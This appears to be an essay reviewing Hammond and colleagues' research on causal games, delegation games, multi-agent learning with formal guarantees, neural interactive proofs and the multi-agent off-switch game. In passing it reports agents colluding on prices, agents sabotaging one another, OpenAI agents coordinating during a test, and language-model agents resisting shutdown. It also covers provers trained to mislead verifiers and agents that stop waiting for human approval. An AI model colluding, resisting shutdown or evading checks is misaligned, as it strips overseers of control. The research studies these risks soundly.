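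The same equilibrium also shows how the paper's three kinds of question differ. A prediction starts from an observation. If we see that a worker went to university, the worker must be hard-working and can expect a payoff of 4. An intervention changes something from outside. If somebody secretly makes a worker go, we learn nothing about the worker's temperament, so the average cost of university is 1.5 and the expected payoff is 3.5. A counterfactual is about what would have happened otherwise, for example if a worker who stayed away had gone. That worker is lazy with probability two thirds, so the expected payoff from going would have been about 3.33. (The paper gives 3.5, apparently by mistake, since its own method requires this update.) Counterfactuals need a more detailed model, a structural causal game, which puts all the randomness into separate variables so that the random outcomes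 can be kept the same in the real and imagined worlds.

The effect of an intervention also depends on who knows about it. Suppose nobody goes to university, as in the first equilibrium, and a new law then sends everybody. If the firm doesn't know about the law, its hiring system applies its old rule for graduates. That rule could be anything, because there were no graduates to test it on. The worker gets 3.5 if the system hires every graduate and −1.5 if it hires none. If the firm knows about the law in advance, it can work out that half of all graduates are now hard-working. Hiring a graduate is worth 0.5 to the firm on average and rejecting one −0.5, so it hires them all and the worker gets 3.5.

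Hammond and colleagues call an intervention "pre-policy" if the agents know of it when they choose their strategies and "post-policy" if they don't. In the graph, a pre-policy intervention can change a decision-rule node, and the other agents then adjust their rules. A post-policy intervention changes the decision and leaves all the rules unchanged. Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university. A degree is then unrelated to temperament, so a firm that knows about the lottery hires everybody. The table shows the worker's expected payoff, with ranges that cover all three equilibria.

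| Intervention | Firm does not know | Firm knows in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody goes | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

Hammond and colleagues also modelled a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to ban home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The regulator expected customers to gain on average. The model has two insurers and one customer, and uses market figures from 2013–18. Before the ban, both insurers charge new customers £206, their cost per policy, and existing customers £244. After the ban, one charges everybody £288 and the other £250. Since 28% of customers never switch and switching costs the rest £38, the insurers do better by exploiting existing customers than by competing for new ones. The customer's average benefit falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching,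 both insurers charge £224 and the benefit rises to £72. A model with two firms that set prices once is too simple for a forecast, but it shows how a rule meant to help customers can leave them worse off when firms adapt to it.

### Threats, mistakes and forgetting

Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that no sensible agent would carry out. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), Hammond, Fox and colleagues showed how to rule out these equilibria by splitting a diagram into subgames. Each subgame can be analysed separately because nothing outside it affects the best decisions inside it.

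In one example, two driverless taxis choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door, and the second taxi sees where the first has stopped. Suppose the second taxi's rule is to stop at the expensive hotel whatever the first does. The first taxi then does best at the cheap hotel, and neither gains by changing its rule alone. But the second taxi's rule is a threat that it would do better not to carry out. If the first taxi stopped at the expensive hotel anyway, the second would get a payoff of 2 by following it and 3 by going to the cheap one. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes this threat because it requires best responses in every subgame. An agent that could bind itself in advance would make the threat credible, which is one of the dangers of commitment in the 2025 report.

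A stricter test is whether an equilibrium survives a tiny chance of mistakes. In another example from the 2021 paper, two governments use algorithms to decide whether to launch cyberattacks on each other. There is one equilibrium where both attack and another where neither does. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings no net gain or loss, but a government that holds back suffers badly if the other attacks. Even a very small chance of an accidental attack therefore makes attacking the better choice, so only the equilibrium where both attack survives.

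A game with several moves is usually drawn as a tree. Hammond and colleagues also proved that converting this tree into a diagram preserves the game's Nash equilibria. Every subgame in the tree has a counterpart in the diagram, and the diagram sometimes has more subgames, which can rule out more empty threats.

An equilibrium may not exist if agents forget things. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023), which Hammond co-wrote, distinguishes forgetful agents, which lose track of what they saw or did, from absent-minded agents, which cannot tell whether they have already made a decision. Its example of absent-mindedness is a driver who gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for driving past both. The exits look the same to the driver, so the driver must use the same rule at each. Always leaving gives 0 and never leaving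 gives 1. Driving on with probability *p* at each exit gives 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² on average, which peaks at 4/3 when *p* is two thirds.

In their example of forgetfulness, Bob plays matching pennies against Alice, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Bob must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten what he submitted. He loses if the two moves differ. If he always picks heads, Alice can exploit it, but if he tosses a coin each time, he forfeits half his games. Fox and colleagues show that no equilibrium exists if Bob randomises separately at each step, but one does if he randomises once at the start and follows the resulting plan both times. A team of agents with one goal and no way to communicate is in much the same position as Bob, and a random number in their shared instructions could serve as the plan.

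### Delegation games

The hiring system in the job market has the same payoffs as the firm, so it is perfectly aligned by assumption. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), Oliver Sourbut, Hammond and Harriet Wood drop this assumption and give principals and agents separate payoffs. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act.

In their example, two driverless cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 and the beach road 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

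| | Car 2: motorway | Car 2: beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1: beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that the passengers value the roads exactly as their cars do. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If they took different roads, the average would be 4, and each could get that average by taking turns over many trips. Their failure to cooperate therefore lowers the average by 1. However skilled the cars are, they cannot get both passengers 6, because the passengers cannot both have the motorway to themselves. If one passenger prefers the beach road and the car takes the motorway anyway, that is a failure of control rather than cooperation.

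The paper divides both kinds of failure into alignment problems and capability problems, and defines a measure for each of the four resulting types. Each measure equals 1 when there are no such problems.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | How close an agent gets to its best possible result, given what the others do |
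| **Cooperation** | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another's | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best average payoff the agents close |

The main theorem limits the principals' loss *L*, the difference between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they get:

*L* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m*ᵢ(1 − *A*ᵢ) + *r*[(*E* − *E*′) + (1 − *C*)(*B* − *E*)] + *R*

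The first term is the loss from agents' misalignment with their principals. *A*ᵢ is the alignment of agent *i* with its principal, *m*ᵢ is the strength of that principal's preferences, *n* is the number of principals, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures differences in preferences. Inside the square brackets, *B* is the agents' best possible average payoff, *E* is their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and *E*′ is the worst average that their individual mistakes can lead to. *E* − *E*′ is the loss from those mistakes, and (1 − *C*)(*B* − *E*) is the loss from poor cooperation, where *C* is the agents' collective capability. The factor *r* converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs. The remainder *R* is zero if the conversion rate is the same for every pair or if all the agents have the same preferences.

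For two loyal cars that make no mistakes, the first term and the loss from mistakes are both zero. The cars do no better than the equilibrium, so *C* is 0 and the limit is 4 − 3 = 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose.

Hammond and his co-authors also prove that perfect control puts almost no limit on the loss. In some two-player games with a single equilibrium, loyal and individually flawless agents lose nearly the whole range between the best and worst payoffs. The ticket website has the same structure. When both agents flood it, each principal loses 2 out of a range of 5, or 40%. If mutual restraint were worth 99, mutual flooding 1, flooding alone 100 and holding back alone 0, the loss would be 98%. Alignment between agents and principals is therefore not enough to guarantee good outcomes, though the proof does not show how often real agents face such games.

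Giving the agents similar goals is not enough either. In another family of games, the agents' preferences become almost identical as the number of available actions grows, yet they lose nearly everything in the only equilibrium. The paper concludes that all four conditions together are sufficient for good outcomes, because when all four measures equal 1, the theorem's limit on the principals' losses is zero. But agents that are loyal to principals with different aims cannot all have the same preferences. Such agents still reach the principals' Pareto frontier if they are perfect in the other three respects, but they may miss the highest total payoff by giving too much weight to a principal who cares little about the outcome.

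To test the theory, the researchers generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied each measure in turn while holding the other three at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The theoretical limit was looser in larger games. The researchers also tried to estimate the measures from observed play. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability requires knowing what else the agents could have done. Their method requires observations of the agents acting both alone and together.

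### Do the models fit real AI agents?

A modeller has to draw the graph, and a missing arrow can hide the problem the model is meant to find. Anthropic's pricing agents colluded through a public list of offers after the researchers had closed the agents' private channels. A modeller who left out the arrows from that list to the agents' decisions would have seen no way for them to coordinate. The modeller also chooses which nodes count as decisions. A deterrence example in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) becomes a two-agent game once the adversary's attack is a decision with its own payoffs. Hammond and colleagues list methods for learning a game's graph from data as future work. Their framework also assumes that every agent knows the true probabilities and payoffs in the game, which is a strong assumption for agents that meet as strangers online.

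A question about a game with several equilibria may have several answers. In the insurance model, the share of customers who switch could be anywhere from 0% to 72% before the ban, and either 0% or 43.2% after it. Hammond and colleagues conclude that the ban reduces switching by 14.4 percentage points, but this assumes that all the equilibria are equally likely. With some other choices of equilibria, switching would rise. Researchers can instead use the framework to report the whole range, or to check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, which is safer but often less informative. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the model for design instead of prediction, applying pre-policy interventions to steer agents that learn by trial and error towards an outcome the designer wants.

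Computation is another constraint. Koller and Milch describe landowners along a new road who each decide what to build after seeing only the plots just before theirs. Their diagram grows in proportion to the number of landowners, while a game tree grows exponentially. The savings are smaller when everybody's decision depends on everybody else's. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that solving a two-player constant-sum game becomes NP-hard if even one player has imperfect recall, meaning that they forget earlier information, so no known method is fast in every case. The experiments on delegation games left out randomised strategies because no method for finding all the approximate equilibria worked at scale.

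The most serious doubt is whether language-model agents play equilibria. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) notes that solving a causal game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, but GPT-4o sometimes identified its best move and then picked a move at random. Hammond and colleagues can reply that their framework can also model agents that don't play best responses, such as those that settle for a good enough result or choose at random. Delegation games also measure how far agents fall short of a best response. These replies defend the mathematics, but predicting what agents will do still requires experiments to find out how they choose. The theorem about perfect control is less exposed to this doubt, because it shows that loyal agents can do badly even when they reason perfectly.

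Payoffs are also hard to specify, because a language model does not come with a list of its goals, and those goals may change during the interaction. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the assumption that other agents' decisions have no causal effect on an agent's utility function. Anthropic's three rewriting agents began with a programming task and ended up sabotaging one another, and it is hard to say whether their goals had changed or only their beliefs about the others. A modeller could add a node for an agent's changing goal, but would then need to know what changes it.

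Newer work takes up both causal games and delegation games. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists structural causal games among the forerunners of its framework, and argues there is a strong case that systems need causal models to cope when conditions change. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes a case similar to the one for delegation games, but puts more weight on what agents know and their principals don't. It argues that economists already have tools for this problem, and that specially designed training rewards cannot be the whole solution because they have not stopped agents from developing self-preservation goals.

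## Formal guarantees for learning agents, and whether they hold for groups

Causal games and delegation games describe what follows from agents' incentives. In his doctoral research at Oxford, Hammond also studied agents that learn by trial and error, including how to specify exactly what they should do and check that they do it. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from powerful technologies, he said he aimed to develop techniques to "identify or induce particular properties" of multi-agent systems at their equilibria.

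In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Rewards are a clumsy way to express a requirement such as "always avoid the hazard and eventually reach the goal". If reaching the goal adds 10 and entering the hazard subtracts 5, an agent that can reach the goal only through the hazard will go through it. Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, showed how a team of agents can learn from the requirement itself. Earlier methods with similar guarantees handled only one agent and one requirement, and running such a method separately on each member of a team can work badly or never settle on stable policies.

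### From a requirement to a reward

The designer writes the requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The example becomes G ¬hazard ∧ F goal, where G means "always", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and F means "eventually". The designer must label the states that count as hazard or goal, but nobody needs to know in advance how the environment responds to the agents' actions.

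A standard procedure converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of progress. For this formula, three states are enough:

| Current state | If the agents hit the hazard | If they are safely at the goal | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Failed | Reached | Searching |
| Reached | Failed | Reached | Reached |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

"Reached" is the accepting state. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in an accepting state infinitely often, so here the agents must reach the goal and never touch the hazard, either before or after.

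The next step combines the automaton with the environment. Each state of the combined game pairs an environment state with an automaton state, such as "both robots in the corridor, still searching". The automaton state serves as memory, which the robots need because the right move in the corridor may depend on whether the team has already been to the goal.

The agents receive a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. Reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards, say by 10% a step, but that would teach the agents to favour faster routes over safer ones. A two-step shortcut that is safe 80% of the time would be worth more than a ten-step route that is always safe, since 0.8 × 0.9² is 0.65 and 0.9¹⁰ is 0.35. Hammond and colleagues instead discount only at steps that bring a reward. With a factor of 0.9, a run that satisfies the formula is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10,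 however long the agents took to reach the goal. A run that collects five rewards and then hits the hazard is worth about 4.1, or 41% as much. With a factor of 0.99, the two runs are worth 100 and 4.9, so the failed run is worth only about 5% as much. They prove that if the factor is close enough to 1, any policy that maximises this value also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

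Removing the discount between rewards creates a new problem. Suppose an agent can either stay put or make an attempt that succeeds 10% of the time and is worth 1 on average. After two lucky attempts, it may estimate the value of an attempt at 1.45. If it then stays put for a while, a standard learning rule raises its estimate for staying towards the same inflated figure, because the agent could still make an attempt later. Further attempts bring the estimate for attempting back to 1, but nothing lowers the estimate for staying, so the agent stays put for ever. The paper's remedy is "patient" learning, which normally waits for a reward before updating the estimates for the states that led to it.

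The full algorithm, called Almanac, learns these values and, more slowly, uses them to adjust each agent's policy. All the agents maximise the same weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying each specification. The way the designer divides the requirement into specifications can change which plan scores higher. Suppose "avoid the hazard" and "reach the goal" are separate specifications with equal weights. A plan that always reaches the goal through the hazard scores 0.5, while a plan that achieves both aims 40% of the time, and neither otherwise, scores 0.4. If the designer joins the two aims in one formula, the first plan scores 0 and the second, safer plan still scores 0.4.

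### What the guarantee is worth

The main theorem describes the limit as training continues indefinitely. If each agent stores only its own policy, the team converges to roughly a Nash equilibrium, which can be a bad one, as with the two drivers who toss coins. If each agent stores a policy for the whole team, and all of them use the same random numbers, they converge to roughly the best achievable result, but this takes more memory and computation. The remaining error vanishes if the policies are flexible enough.

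Even the best achievable result may be poor. If no policy satisfies the formula more than 60% of the time, a team that meets the guarantee still fails at least 40% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour during training, when agents may discover the hazard by encountering it.

Among other conditions, the theorem requires that there be finitely many states and actions, and that the agents can get from any state of the combined game to any other, whatever policies they follow. Taken literally, the second condition is not met, because nothing leads out of the "failed" state. But Almanac restarts the agents at random during training, which provides a way out.

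Testing the algorithm was difficult because no amount of observation can show that agents will always avoid something. If they hit a hazard once in 10,000 steps on average, a 1,000-step test would miss it about 90% of the time, even though they are certain to hit it eventually. Hammond and colleagues instead compared Almanac's policies with results from PRISM, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a complete model. They trained the policies for 5,000 episodes on random games with one to five agents and one or two specifications. In the settings PRISM could handle, which had at most 512 states, the learned policies fell short of the optimum by about 0.2 on average and by 0.54 in the worst setting. If the best possible team would succeed 90% of the time, a typical learned team would succeed about 70% of the time. The theorem guarantees convergence in the limit, but these teams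 were still well short of the optimum when training ended.

Almanac also leaves out the clash of interests in the ticket website example. Its agents share one objective, so somebody has to decide before training starts how much each principal's wishes count.

### Ranking objectives in strict order

Temporal logic specifications don't reward speed, so Almanac optimises for speed only among policies that satisfy the specifications equally well. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed general methods for strictly ranking objectives in this way in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

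Suppose a car can creep, drive or race, with estimated safety values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.70 and speed values of 2, 5 and 9. With a tolerance of 0.02, the agent rules out racing because its safety value is more than 0.02 below the highest, then chooses driving over creeping because it is faster. Racing would be ruled out however fast it was, whereas a weighted sum of safety and speed would favour racing for some weights. The designer also doesn't need to know in advance how safe the car can be.

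Skalse and colleagues proved that one family of their algorithms converges to a policy that correctly follows the ranking of objectives if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions. Designers usually can't know that gap beforehand, but they also proved a limit on the loss on the top two objectives when the tolerance is too large. Because the agent has to try every action, including dangerous ones, it becomes safe only in the limit.

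In a simulated grid with unsafe squares, two of the ranked methods earned the most reward while staying about as safe as most of their rivals. A third was the safest but earned no reward. At a busy simulated road junction, all the methods had about as many collisions as an agent that moved at random, but they still learned to reach the destination more often. The paper calls this failing gracefully, which is generous when safety is the top objective, because a car that cannot learn to avoid crashes should probably not be driven.

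### Checking an agent that is stronger than the checker

These methods need a precisely written objective, which is often impractical for tasks such as writing a program to a customer's description. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained a weaker but trusted model, the verifier, to check the work of a stronger, untrusted one, the prover, by exchanging messages with it. The idea comes from complexity theory. For example, to check whether two networks have the same structure, the verifier can pick a random node in one and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. If the prover keeps finding good matches, the structures are probably the same.

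In a valid proof system, the verifier usually accepts correct work from an honest prover and usually rejects incorrect work, whatever the prover sends. The two error rates must add up to less than 1, which rules out a verifier that tosses a coin. Hammond and Adam-Day turned this definition into a game in which the verifier gains by being right and the prover gains whenever the verifier accepts, whether or not the work is correct. The verifier commits to a strategy first, and the prover then responds as well as it can. If the problem has a valid proof system, the approximate equilibria of this game are exactly the valid systems. An older design, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier then decides, lacks this property.

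In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, checking Python programs with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the two best protocols were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Part of this gain came from a weak baseline, since a later change to the training procedure made the lone verifier much more accurate but had little effect on the protocols' average accuracy. In the original runs, most protocols also reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. This reduction is better evidence for the theory than the gain in average accuracy, because the theory concerns worst cases. Both models are now old, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

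The theorem's guarantee does not extend to the trained verifiers, because training on examples may never reach the equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the current method does not guarantee safety. They add that it trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill might also work on people.

One of the two best protocols has two provers, so that the verifier can question them separately and check their answers against each other. In theory, this lets the verifier check harder problems, provided the provers cannot communicate during the questioning. The coordination between OpenAI agents during a test in 2026 suggests that keeping capable agents apart may be difficult.

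### An off switch for one agent

Another safeguard is to make agents corrigible, meaning that they will wait for human approval and let people correct them or switch them off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible.

They started from the off-switch game for a single agent, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It has the same objective as the human but is uncertain of the action's value, *u*. The human knows *u* but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability e^(*u*/β)/(1 + e^(*u*/β)), where β measures human irrationality. When β is 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time.

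Waiting allows the human to block a harmful action, but the human may also block a good one. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). It acts without asking if μ is above this range and switches itself off if μ is below it.

An agent with μ = 1.5, σ = 2 and β = 1 waits, because μ is below the limit of 4/2 = 2. With a more erratic human (β = 2), the limit falls to 1 and the agent acts. It also acts if β stays at 1 but better information cuts σ to 1, because the limit is then 0.5. So in this model, an agent that becomes better informed may stop waiting for approval, even though it still wants what the human wants.

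Real agents may not be corrigible even when acting alone. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents resisted shutdown to finish a task, in one case despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

### Two agents and two off switches

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two nations whose AI systems both detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each system can act immediately, wait for human approval or switch itself off.

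| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it is corrigible on its own. If system 2 waits, system 1 also does better by waiting, getting 6 rather than 4. But if system 2 acts, system 1 gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. The same is true with the systems swapped, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to wait, and also for both to act.

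Agrawal and colleagues count a group as corrigible only if everybody waiting is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium without randomisation, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options, so one bad equilibrium is enough to fail. That is a reasonable standard for a guarantee, but it doesn't predict what the systems will do. In this table, each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. A system also loses more by being the only one to abandon mutual waiting (2) than by being the only one to abandon mutual action (1). If system 1 thinks system 2 will act with probability *q*, and otherwise wait, it expects 6 − 4*q* from waiting and 4 − *q* from acting, so it should act only if *q* is above two thirds.

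The table therefore shows that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show that it is likely. But a promise to wait might not be enough to prevent it, because even a system that is going to act does better if the other one waits (4 instead of 3).

The authors also note that the table does not directly fit their general model, in which one human oversees all the agents and everyone receives the same actual payoff. The published version replaces it with an example that does. Two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, under one manager with β = 1. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other agent's to be worth −0.48, with σ = 1. The limit is 0.5, so each would wait if the other were off. If both campaigns run, they split one budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. The table shows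 what each agent expects.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can gain 0.02 by acting instead, because waiting allows the manager to run only the campaign that agent 1 distrusts. Agent 2 then does better by acting too. Each agent expects to do better if both wait than if both act, but both acting is the only equilibrium without randomisation, even when the agents can switch themselves off. This is stronger evidence than the cyber-crisis table, where two waiting systems had no reason to change. However, some of the margins are tiny, and the agents' 0.48 is only just inside the limit.

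### When corrigibility carries over

Individual corrigibility carries over to the group if the value of the agents' joint action is the sum of the values of their individual actions. Agent 2's action then adds the same amount to the value of each of agent 1's options, so agent 1 chooses as it would alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any beliefs with well-defined averages, and the argument extends to any number of agents.

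If the values are not additive, the result depends on beliefs. When agent 2 acts, agent 1's decision depends on its marginal contribution, which is the value of both actions together minus the value of agent 2's action alone. Agent 1 waits exactly when this contribution passes the single-agent test for waiting. In the advertising example, the contribution is 0.4 times the difference between the campaigns' values. Agent 1 expects it to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32 if the two values are independent. This expected contribution is above the limit of 0.16, so agent 1 acts. If agent 1 expected the same value from both campaigns, its expected contribution would be zero and it would wait.

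A group with such even-handed beliefs is not always corrigible, because the definition also counts an agent as failing if it prefers switching itself off to waiting. A group that switches off too readily is inconvenient, but hardly out of human control. In the paper's plot for agents with these beliefs, the failures involve switching off or having no equilibrium without randomisation.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive result "knife-edge" because slight departures from additivity can break corrigibility. They add in a footnote that such failures are the norm, but leave the supporting plots to a later version. But a slight departure affects only some agents. Suppose acting together brings a bonus of 0.15 on top of the sum, with σ and β both 1. If the other agent acts, an agent with a mean between 0.35 and 0.5 will act where it would have waited alone, but one with a mean of 0.2 will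 still wait.

A designer can use this result by keeping the agents' tasks separate. If the firm gave each campaign its own budget, so that the campaigns' values simply added together, both advertising agents would wait. In the model, agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and know one another's beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues leave groups with several principals to future work and expect that case to be harder, so their theorems do not yet cover the two nations in the cyber crisis.
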